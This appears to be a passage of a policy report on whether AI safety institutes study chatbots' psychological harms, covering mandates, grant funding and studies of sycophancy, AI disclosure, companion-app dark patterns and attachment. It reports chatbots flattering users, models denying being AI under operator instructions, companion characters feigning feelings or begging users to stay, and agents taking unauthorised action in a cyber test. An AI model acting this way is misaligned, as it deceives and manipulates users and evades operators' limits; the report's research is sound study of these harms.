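In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had run the institute. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption. The institute and the Cabinet Office's core functions are now part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government announced no change in what the institute studies.

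The move may still affect work on psychological harms. Policy on online safety went to a different department, the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Previously, one secretary of state was responsible for both the researchers who study chatbots and the officials who write the rules on harmful online services. A finding about dependence now has to be passed from one department to another before it can change those rules. The reorganisation also broke up the department to which Kyle had assigned the work on bias.

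Ministers defended the changes by arguing that technology underpins all industry and public services and should not be treated as a separate sector. They also wanted a stronger centre of government, with an AI taskforce to direct strategy. The Institute for Government, a think tank, replied that the old department "made sense" because its founders had thought it through and brought related policy areas together.

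Closeness to the prime minister could give the institute's warnings more weight. It also puts the institute in the same office as the people promoting AI, who may not welcome evidence that chatbots harm their users. This conflict is not new, because the old department was also responsible for both the institute and promoting AI.

### The US centre and "demonstrable risks"

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would be industry's main contact in government for testing AI, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead evaluations of capabilities "that may pose risks to national security". Those evaluations would "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity,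 biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

"Demonstrable" seems to mean supported by evidence, and psychological harm would meet that standard fairly well. Courts have chat logs from people who died, and researchers have hundreds of thousands of messages from users with delusions. By contrast, nobody has shown that AI helped anyone carry out a mass-casualty biological attack. The word may instead mean that testers can demonstrate the danger in a laboratory, as they can when a model writes working attack code. Emotional dependence is harder to demonstrate that way.

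The choice between these readings matters less than the centre's remit, which is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security. "Such as" allows for examples beyond those listed, but only other security risks. Loneliness or delusion in private users therefore falls outside the remit, however strong the evidence for it.

Everyday psychological harms could come within the centre's mandate in one way, because the centre also assesses "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' AI systems. It could investigate a Chinese company's companion app that nudged lonely Americans towards Beijing's view of Taiwan, but it would have no evident reason to investigate an American company's app that used the same technique to sell subscriptions. The mandate distinguishes the two cases by who is behind the system, although users of both apps might suffer the same loss of control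 over their beliefs.

Another of the centre's tasks is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The US centre might therefore argue against another country's restrictions on companion chatbots, even if they were meant to protect teenagers.

Lutnick presented the change as an end to restrictions on innovators and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Paulo Carvao (2025) pointed to a contradiction between Lutnick's promise to hold AI systems to national security standards and his promise that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao saw the reform as a continued commitment to standards, with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation.

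Others were relieved that the body had survived at all. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. He seems right about weapons and cyber-attacks, but continuing that mission offers nothing to anyone who had hoped the institute would also look at social harms.

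The politics behind the change go back to the 2024 election. In an article about NIST's later decision to rename its AI consortium of outside organisations, The National (2026) traced the administration's approach to the Republican platform, which promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Research on chatbots and mental health would fit naturally under human flourishing, but the centre's mandate does not include the phrase.

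### The second US renaming

In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the president's view that AI had only a branding problem, and questioned whether a new term would solve anything. By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

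The mandate barely changed when the centre was renamed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list of tasks with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits, and it keeps the sentence on demonstrable risks and its three examples. An outsider therefore can't tell from the new name whether the centre's interests have widened or narrowed.

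Critics found the terminology absurd. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a briefing on 13 November, after a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the country. When a reporter asked the homeland security secretary whether AI might be responsible, he first corrected the reporter's choice of words.

A more serious dispute is over who controls the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that politicians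 could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Defenders answer that closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

In Congress, too, the centre's supporters have tended to value it for its security work. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited the centre's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and its research on security vulnerabilities. Such arguments may protect the centre's budget, but they are not reasons to add psychological harm to its tasks.

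### Harmful manipulation in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU details what it expects on "harmful manipulation" in a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Its particular concerns are long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

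According to an analysis by ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, the code makes this one of four risks that need particular attention, along with loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies must write scenarios for how each risk could arise. They must also identify further risks themselves, under five broad types: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole.

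Ordinary emotional dependence does not fit the definition of harmful manipulation well. A woman might talk to a general-purpose chatbot every night and gradually stop seeing her friends. The conversations are long and she may not notice what is happening, two of the features that concern the experts. But nobody is strategically distorting her behaviour, and the chatbot may simply be pleasant and always available.

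The answer changes if a company trains its model to keep people talking. Suppose it rewards the model for replies that make users stay, and the model learns to feign loneliness whenever someone says goodnight. This looks much more like harmful manipulation, because the company is pursuing a goal, the method is deceptive, and with millions of users it reaches a large population. A harder case is a model that learns the same behavior by accident, from users who happened to rate clinging replies highly. The AI Office or a court would have to settle whether "strategic" requires a human strategist.

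Dependence could also fall under the AI Act as a risk to public health, but it would have to meet the Act's general definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL, a regulatory consultancy, quotes. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to things like public health. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has the reach, and widespread depression or self-harm would be a public health problem. But if people become as dependent on a weak model as on a strong one, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. The same difficulty arises under the UK institute's second factor.

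The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) had a different criticism of the definition. It welcomed the reference to harmful manipulation but found it "too vague to capture the depth and complexity" of the risks to democracy. It objected that the code covers those risks only under this heading, and asked for more detail on elections and civic participation. That detail would help regulators protect elections, but it might also tie the term more closely to politics and make it harder to apply to companion chatbots.

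The companies that signed the code are still working out how to apply it. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories discussed at its third meeting how to identify manipulation scenarios. If the AI Office accepts a company's scenario about dependence, that could do more to bring dependence within the EU's remit than any argument over the code's wording.

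### Australia, other members of the network, and China

Australia's mandate is among the most openly worded. The government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, placed it in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and gave it A$29.9 million over four years. It wants the institute to examine both "upstream" risks, which arise from how developers build models, and "downstream" harms to people when they use AI. The wording does not mention psychological harm, but "downstream" harms would naturally include illness caused by a chatbot. Australian officials could therefore study dependence without a new mandate, though they are not required to.

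Japan's institute, founded in February 2024 with a staff of about 23, works mainly on guidance and testing methods. It advises evaluators to check for manipulation as well as misinformation. Singapore's institute grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. It has no published brief on psychological harm, but it is interested in testing AI systems in the settings where people use them, which would suit research on companion apps better than focusing on models alone.

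South Korea placed its institute in a large electronics research organisation in November 2024, to deal with risks from technical failure, misuse and loss of control. Canada founded its institute the same month to further research on the risks of advanced AI, with CA$50 million over five years. The Indian government steered its institute towards setting standards, identifying risks and detecting harm, rather than regulation, and wants research that reflects India's languages and social diversity. None of the three mentions emotional dependence in its stated priorities. Because their remits are so general, this is weak evidence that anyone meant to exclude it.

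China's AI Safety Governance Framework is national guidance rather than an institute's mandate, and China is not a member of the network. But the 2025 version lists addiction to and dependence on humanlike AI as a risk in the same document as loss of human control, which no mandate in the network does as plainly. Its drafters evidently saw no need to choose between the two subjects. However, adding a risk to a list takes little work, whereas an institute that takes on another subject has to find the staff to study it.

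In the table, "included" means an official document names an everyday psychological harm as something to address, and "unmentioned" means the body's published priorities neither name such harms nor rule them out.

| Body | Host | Named priorities | Everyday psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office, within the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience, human influence | Included in the 2023 founding paper and the 2025 research agenda; unmentioned in the 2025 ministerial statement |
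| US centre | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign AI systems | Unmentioned, and outside the national security scope unless a foreign adversary is involved |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Manipulation included; dependence unmentioned, but possible as a public health risk |
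| Australia's institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Upstream risks in models, downstream harms to people | Unmentioned, though "downstream harms" would cover it |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation guidance and testing methods | Manipulation included; dependence unmentioned |
| Singapore's institute | Nanyang Technological University | Testing of models and of systems in use | Unmentioned |
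| South Korea's institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Technical failure, misuse, loss of control | Unmentioned |
| Canada's institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Research on the risks of advanced AI | Unmentioned |
| India's institute | IndiaAI Mission, under the electronics and IT ministry | Standards, risk identification, harm detection | Unmentioned |
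| China's framework (guidance, not an institute) | National cybersecurity standards committee | Broad catalogue of AI risks, including loss of control | Included: addiction to and dependence on humanlike AI |

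## What the institutes fund and study in practice

The UK institute does more work on everyday psychological harms than Peter Kyle's 2025 statement about security suggests. It employs researchers to study how AI affects the people who use it, and it has paid for an outside study of companion apps. But this work is a small part of what it funds and publishes.

### The two UK teams

AISI's *Research Assistant*, a 2026 job advertisement, describes the Human Influence team's task as measuring the effects of frontier AI on users, identifying "risks to human agency and wellbeing" and finding ways to reduce them. It also lists sycophancy among the team's subjects. It doesn't limit the work to harms involving a criminal or a hostile state, so the team can properly study the lonely man who withdraws from his friends, even if nobody is exploiting him.

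The team had studied nearly 100,000 people by the time Gausen gave a talk on its research. Most of them were in the persuasion study of 77,000 people, so the total is a poor guide to how much effort goes into relationships or wellbeing. The advertised job was a six-month contract, which is too short for a study that follows users for years.

The Societal Resilience team monitors how people and organisations use frontier AI and assesses the risks on the government's behalf. In the summer of 2025 it set out four priorities in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*: over-reliance on AI in critical infrastructure, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. On emotional dependence, the team was concerned that humanlike systems could leave users, especially young or vulnerable ones, open to manipulation and unhealthy attachment. It also wrote that chatbots had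 already influenced young people towards self-harm.

The team looks for risks that current or near-term frontier AI makes possible, that could cause serious harm, and that the team can realistically track and reduce. Emotional dependence meets these criteria more easily than those in the research agenda, because AI companions make this kind of dependence possible whether or not better models deepen it.

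The team's methods include collecting web data and running experiments on how people use AI, which partly make up for companies' control over their own chat logs. The team also wants to develop measures that AI companies, regulators and communities of users could adopt.

### Two grant schemes

In May 2024 the UK government announced up to £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", or how society can cope with the effects of AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reported that the programme was meant to broaden the institute's remit to include this field. Research on emotional dependence could have fitted the programme well.

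None of the 20 projects that won Systemic AI Safety Grants mentions companions, emotional dependence or mental health in its title. AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, which announced the awards in April 2025, lists projects on subjects such as judicial decisions, driverless vehicles, telecoms networks and disinformation during emergencies. The closest projects are about the use of language models in clinical care and the risks of AI in wearable devices. Both might touch on users' wellbeing, but it does not appear to be an aim of either project.

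Outside reviewers cut more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final selection. The institute may have rejected good proposals on chatbots and mental health, or it may have received none. The competition also opened in October 2024, seven months before the institute published a research agenda that included emotional bonds with AI. That it funded no project on chatbots and mental health is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to avoid the subject.

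The institute launched its Challenge Fund in March 2025, three weeks after changing its name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described a £5 million programme focused on areas critical to national security. Universities and non-profit organisations in any country could apply for £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to AISI's *Grants*. The fund would pay for 25 projects at the maximum grant.

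Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four research areas: safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Control means limiting the damage an AI system could do even if it worked against its operators, and alignment means making systems reliably act as people intend. The societal resilience team used the fund to support outside work on its own four priorities, which included emotional dependence. Three months after the launch, AISI reported over a hundred applications and said it had revised the fund's priorities to match the research agenda more closely. The fund closed to applicants on 1 August 2025, according to Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement site.

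The institute's grants page does not list the Challenge Fund's winners, so outsiders learn of awards mainly from the recipients. At least one award, to Trinity College Dublin, concerns everyday psychological harm.

The institute has also supported research on how chatbots affect extreme beliefs. *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, examines whether chatbots' replies start, interrupt, sustain or intensify harmful conversations when users bring up extremist or conspiratorial themes. ISD concluded that the radicalisation risk posed by chatbots differs from that posed by social media and extremist forums. A minister could justify this work on security grounds alone, but an agreeable chatbot that draws someone deeper into a conspiracy theory may damage that person's control over their own beliefs even if they never become violent.

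### The Trinity study of companion apps

In November 2025, Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab announced its grant for a project called "An Analysis of AI Companions: Friendship without Boundaries?". According to the university's announcement, *Researchers at Trinity's AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025), the researchers would study how companion apps use deceptive design, how their conversations increase engagement and foster emotional dependence, and how the apps collect and protect data in practice. The university did not give the size of the grant, but under the Challenge Fund's rules it should be between £50,000 and £200,000.

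The main results appeared in May 2026 in *Playing Games with My Heart*. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) started with more than 130 apps and chose five popular ones built to simulate relationships: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In each app, one researcher recorded the screen while following a script that covered signing up, exploring the free features, buying a subscription and going through the steps to cancel it. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it would send. Two people then independently marked the recordings of the later stages and compared their notes.

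They were looking mainly for dark patterns, which are designs that steer a user's choices or distort information for the company's benefit and at the user's expense. They found 276. Of these, 87 involved unclear, missing or misleading information, and 100 involved how the app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross to decline. The other 89 included systems in three of the apps that award levels for the user's "relationship" with a character and unlock features, such as greater intimacy, as the user does more in the app.

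The researchers also recorded 171 cases of anthropomorphism, in which an app presented its character as human. Most often, the character appeared to have feelings, desires or other inner states. Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did while the user was away. Characters often professed a bond with the user soon after the first exchange, and most reacted with sadness or questions when the researcher said they were leaving. Nomi's character begged the user to stay. Rauh and colleagues think these reactions may influence users considerably, because the institute's month-long trial had linked relationship-seeking AI to greater distress at separation.

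The total of 276 does not measure psychological harm. Many of the dark patterns are pricing tricks familiar from shopping sites and mobile games, which may cost users money without affecting their mental health. The markers also disagreed about 12% of the cases in the open-ended group, twice the average rate, often because they could not decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. The relationship levels and the pleas not to leave are much more relevant to dependence, but the researchers did not test how either affects users.

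The researchers answered their question about deceptive design thoroughly. On data, they examined the apps' privacy policies and terms, which show only what companies say they do with data. They learned least about how conversations foster dependence, the question closest to psychological harm. They sent only a few messages during their short walk-throughs, too few to show how a character behaves after weeks of conversation. Answering that question would require following real users, or at least running long simulated conversations.

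AI Accountability Lab's later *Policy Brief on AI Companions* (2026) argued that the use of known manipulative designs is sufficient evidence that companies intend to encourage spending, engagement and personal disclosures. The study by Rauh and colleagues cannot establish intent, because they counted a design as a dark pattern whatever the designer intended. Their count could still help a regulator decide which companies to investigate, and the regulator could then demand internal documents that might reveal intent.

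The lab wants the EU to classify companion apps as "high-risk" under the AI Act and the UK to pass a comparable law. It presented its work to Ireland's data protection and media regulators and submitted it to an EU consultation on consumer law. It also spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute in London but named no British regulator among its contacts. Irish and EU regulators may therefore be the first to use evidence produced with a British grant, although the UK institute can pass the findings to British officials itself.

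### Comparing the sums

The institute's largest grant programme is on alignment. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant was roughly £450,000, more than twice the maximum Trinity could have received.

The £27 million combines the institute's own money with funding from others, including the Canadian and Australian governments' institutes, other British public bodies, charities, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The published figures for the grant schemes measure different things.

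| Scheme | Published sum | What the sum covers | Known awards on everyday psychological harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £8.5 million | The ceiling announced in 2024; the 20 awards made in 2025 come to at most £4 million | None by title |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | The whole programme, across four research areas | Trinity's study of companion apps |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First-round awards from a coalition of governments, companies and charities | Not a stated aim |

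Trinity's grant is at most 4% of the Challenge Fund and less than 1% of the Alignment Project's first round. Differences in how the schemes report their figures cannot explain a gap this large. The gap does not directly measure the institute's priorities, however, because other funders supplied part of the alignment money and were free to choose what to fund. Some alignment research could also help ordinary users. For example, a training method that reduced sycophancy would address both a failure of alignment and a cause of everyday harm.

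Grants also exclude the institute's own staff and experiments, which account for most of its known work on psychological harm. Studies of people can be cheap by the standards of AI research. The Human Influence team paid participants £12 an hour for its work on whether chatbots admit to being AI. If each of the 784 people who supplied questions had spent a full hour on the task, their pay would have totalled less than £10,000. Salaries and computing would add to that, and the institute has published no budget for the team.

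### How a user's phrasing affects sycophancy

The institute publicised two papers in 2026. The first, *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), tested whether how people phrase a message affects how much a chatbot flatters or agrees with them. The researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, ten each on hobbies, relationships, mental health and medical topics. They used a language model to turn each question into ten statements making the same point or its opposite. Some were plain assertions, while others began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the view to "the user". With the original questions, this gave them 440 prompts.

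The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two language models scored every answer on five signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and avoiding disagreement, with up to three points for each. Answers to questions scored close to zero out of 15, while answers to statements scored about 3.6 points (24 percentage points) higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain, and were higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

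When the researchers told a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering, sycophancy fell by more than when they told it not to be sycophantic. It fell further when a separate model rewrote the statement and the answering model received only the question. A developer could add either step to a chatbot without retraining the model.

Part of the difference between questions and statements is almost built into the test. Someone who asks whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds has given no opinion, so the chatbot has little to agree with. The effect of certainty is more informative, because the user always takes a position and only how strongly they hold it changes. It is also more worrying for people with delusions, who are unlikely to rephrase their beliefs as open questions, though they would not have to if the developer built in the rewriting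 step.

The scores also need some caution. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both the judges and two of the three models tested, and Claude gave consistently higher scores than GPT-5. The researchers allowed for this in their statistics, and the main effects remained. AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that the prompts were artificial and the conversations were limited to one message. The researchers did not measure whether less sycophantic answers left users better off. A grieving person, for example, might need some of the validation that the scoring counts against a chatbot.

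Encouragingly, the models were less sycophantic about medical and mental health topics than about hobbies and relationships, perhaps because developers have been more careful where the stakes are higher. But relationship topics include quarrels with a spouse, where bad advice can do lasting damage.

### Whether chatbots admit to being AI

The other paper, *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), deals with honesty about whether the user is talking to a human or an AI. The researchers first studied when people are unsure which it is. Of 503 people in the UK, 62.6% had been unsure, mostly with customer service. The researchers then added Reddit discussions to find rarer but more serious cases, such as financial scams and fake dating profiles.

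Researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would write or say next to find out whether the other speaker was a person or an AI. This produced 3,152 responses in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others tested the speaker with a personal question or suggested a video call. People in the dating scenarios were less likely to ask directly, probably because the question could offend a real person.

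The main test used only the direct questions, because a system that dodges one fails the minimum standard of honesty. The researchers gave models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, and counted how often the models clearly said they were AI. The rate ranged from 8% to 92% among 17 text models and from 10% to 57% among six speech models. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model. A test that always asks "Are you a robot?" could therefore misrepresent how a model responds to real users.

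Operators can also stop models from disclosing that they are AI. When the researchers added the instruction "Never say you are AI" to the best-performing models, disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from nearly 90% with no assigned role to under 5%. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model writes these instructions itself, so good behaviour in the original model gives the app's users little protection.

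In its summary of *RealityTest*, AISI places the research within its wider work on safe interaction between people and AI. It is concerned that people who do not know they are talking to a machine may reveal too much, trust bad advice or fall for a deception. These concerns apply to fraud at least as much as to everyday psychological harm.

The link to emotional dependence is weaker. Most people with an AI companion know it is an AI, although the researchers suggest that this awareness may fade during a long relationship. Only seven of the 356 reports they collected involved companions or AI therapy. People can also become dependent on a chatbot that discloses it is an AI, so disclosure would leave much of the problem unsolved.

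### What the institute published in 2026

AISI's blog, which gives a rough idea of what the institute focuses on, listed 41 posts for 2026 as of 17 November. The institute labels many of its posts by theme, and two had the label "Human Influence", one on sycophancy (28 April) and one on AI identity (8 June).

| Label | Posts in 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|
| Organisation (partnerships, funding, policy) | 9 |
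| Red Team (attacks on models and safeguards, tests for bad behaviour) | 6 |
| Engineering | 5 |
| Chem-Bio | 2 |
| Human Influence | 2 |
| Model Transparency | 1 |
| Analysis | 1 |
| No label | 15 |

The titles and summaries of the 15 posts without a label suggest that none of them covers further work on users. Eight are about the cyber abilities of AI models or cyber defence. The rest cover topics such as testing tools, the use of AI agents, fraud, and an incident in which agents took unauthorised action during a cyber test. So about one post in twenty dealt with influence on people, although human influence is one of six risk domains in the research agenda.

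The institute published no new posts under this label in the five months after June, but that does not show it is losing interest. It published two in 2025, after a full year without any. The subjects have also moved closer to everyday harm. The 2025 posts were about politics, one on voters' use of chatbots and the other on persuasion, while the 2026 posts are about ordinary conversations. Outside work continued too, with the ISD research and the Trinity briefing both appearing in July.

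The number of posts is also a poor measure of staff or money. A cyber team can test a new model and publish the result within weeks, and it has a reason to do so whenever a company releases one. A trial that follows people for a month takes much longer and may produce only one post. The count shows only that the institute posts most often about cyber security.

### Work with other institutes

The UK institute's joint projects in 2026 have a similar emphasis. It worked with the US centre to assess the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, an open model, and with the rest of the international network on evaluation methods. The Canadian and Australian institutes helped it fund alignment research.

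In May 2026 the institute and its Australian counterpart agreed to collaborate on testing methods and share research findings. Australian officials have a mandate broad enough to cover psychological harm to chatbot users, and they could draw on the Human Influence team's trials without first building a similar team.

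## How serious the harms are beside catastrophic risks

The UK institute gives everyday psychological harms a small share of its effort, and whether that share is too small depends partly on how serious the harms are. People who want more work on them can argue that some chatbot users come to real harm and that AI causes part of it. They can add that so many people use chatbots that even a low rate of harm would leave many victims, whose combined losses could match those expected from a terrible but unlikely catastrophe. There is good evidence on how many people turn to AI for comfort, mixed evidence on whether AI makes them worse off, and almost no evidence on how many it seriously injures.

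### How many people turn to AI for comfort

A third of the 2,028 adults in the UK institute's survey had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. All of them had signed up for the institute's month-long trial of conversations with AI. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched them to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. People who volunteer to chat with an AI every weekday may still be keener on it than other adults, so the figures may be somewhat high.

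Of those who had used AI this way, 68% had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% had used companion apps. Most emotional use therefore involves the same kind of model the institutes already test for other dangers.

Other British surveys give different numbers because they measure different things. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* reports that a quarter of regular users look to language models for meaningful conversation. In a survey of 750 people described by the Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge, nearly one in 20 relied on AI for emotional support, and one in 50 had chosen to spend time with an AI companion over a real person. The last figure comes closest to measuring displacement of human company, but it represents only 15 people.

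The largest recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so most were not replacing their friends with AI. Opinions of AI companions varied widely, with almost half of the Australians who had one rating the relationship highly, against 12% in Poland.

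The young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI or AI had made them lonely. Other circumstances may explain both the loneliness and the AI use. According to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to young people's wellbeing than online habits were.

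All these surveys count users, but judging severity requires a count of people harmed. Attempts to measure dependence by questionnaire have produced some implausible results. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% showed light to moderate dependence. That share is hard to believe if dependence has to involve some harm to the user.

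The UK AI Security Institute looked for dependence on the companion app Character.AI by studying a Reddit forum about the app with more than two million members. It compared posts during service outages with those at other times. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes significant spikes in negative posts during outages. Some users wrote of withdrawal symptoms, which Techworld BD lists as anxiety, depression, disturbed sleep and neglected responsibilities.

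An outage hits every user at once, whatever their mood that day, so a sudden rise in distress is hard to attribute to lonely people happening to post more. But any popular service that fails will attract angry posts, and a comparison with outages at an online game or a bank would help to separate grief from irritation. Those who post are also unlikely to be typical of the app's users, so researchers can't reliably estimate from outages how many people depend on their companions, though the outages are good evidence that some do.

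### What a month of conversations did to people

Kirk's trial provides the strongest evidence about cause and effect. The figure of about 3,500 participants usually cited for it combines two trials. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions roughly a month later.

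The researchers used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They identified a pattern in its internal calculations that made it warmer and more personal, then added or subtracted different amounts of that pattern to create five versions. The coldest was formal and impersonal. The warmest made jokes, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in a lasting bond. Users can often get a model to drop a manner set only by written instructions, but they could not easily override this internal change.

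The researchers randomly assigned each person to one version, to a topic (their own emotional life or British policy), and to a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares people who had the warmer, relationship-seeking versions with those who had the colder ones.

| Outcome in the month-long trial | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | 11 points higher out of 100 |
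| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher |
| Feeling that the AI understood them | 10 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, wellbeing) | No clear difference |
| Social health (loneliness, social contact) | No clear difference |

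People came to like the warmer versions less but grew more attached to them. By the end, they felt less understood than at the start, yet were sadder to stop. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and worry when the wanting grows as the liking fades. Kirk and colleagues found this combination in 23% of participants. They estimated that one more person would show it for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Among people who also discussed their emotions, the estimate was one in 11.

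The researchers sorted participants by whether their sadness and enjoyment were rising or falling, without requiring any damage to their lives. Someone who was a little sadder and more bored each Friday could fall into the group, so the result does not show that 23% of people became dependent.

Unlike the attachment results, the health results suggest little average harm. For emotional health, the margin of error runs from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so any average difference between the warmer and colder versions was probably tiny. People felt better just after talking to a warmer version, but this improvement shrank over the weeks.

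People who spent the month discussing their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who debated policy. A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debaters improved while the others stayed much the same. If so, the emotional conversations did no direct harm, but people might have spent the time better. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

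So a design choice can cause attachment, and on average that attachment did not make people ill within a month. But this does not show that chatbots in general are harmless. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the main comparison cannot show whether talking to one is worse than not talking to one. Ten minutes a day with a research model is also mild exposure compared with several hours a night with a companion that someone has named and paid for. And a trial of this size would probably miss rare crises.

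One finding does suggest that ordinary products may have similar effects. People in the trial became most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest put them off. The researchers also had another AI model score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models scored higher, and the typical 2025 model scored a little below the level that produced the most attachment.

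### What happened when people gave up AI

In a later trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of taking AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and offered them $40 a week to stay off AI assistants. Half were asked to abstain for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software on their computers blocked more than thirty assistants.

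Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was still there two weeks after the trial ended. This group also met more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change.

About four in five of these people had used AI socially, but few used it mainly for that. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Some participants explained that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked AI. If that is the cause, an assistant can displace human contact just by answering questions well. Testers who look only for flattery or feigned affection would miss this effect.

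There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who have agreed to give up AI for two weeks may try harder to see their friends. Nearly 30% did not answer the follow-up survey. The benefit was also no greater for people who had spent more time on AI each day, which is surprising if AI was taking up time they would have spent with others. It was greater for people who had held their accounts longer, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

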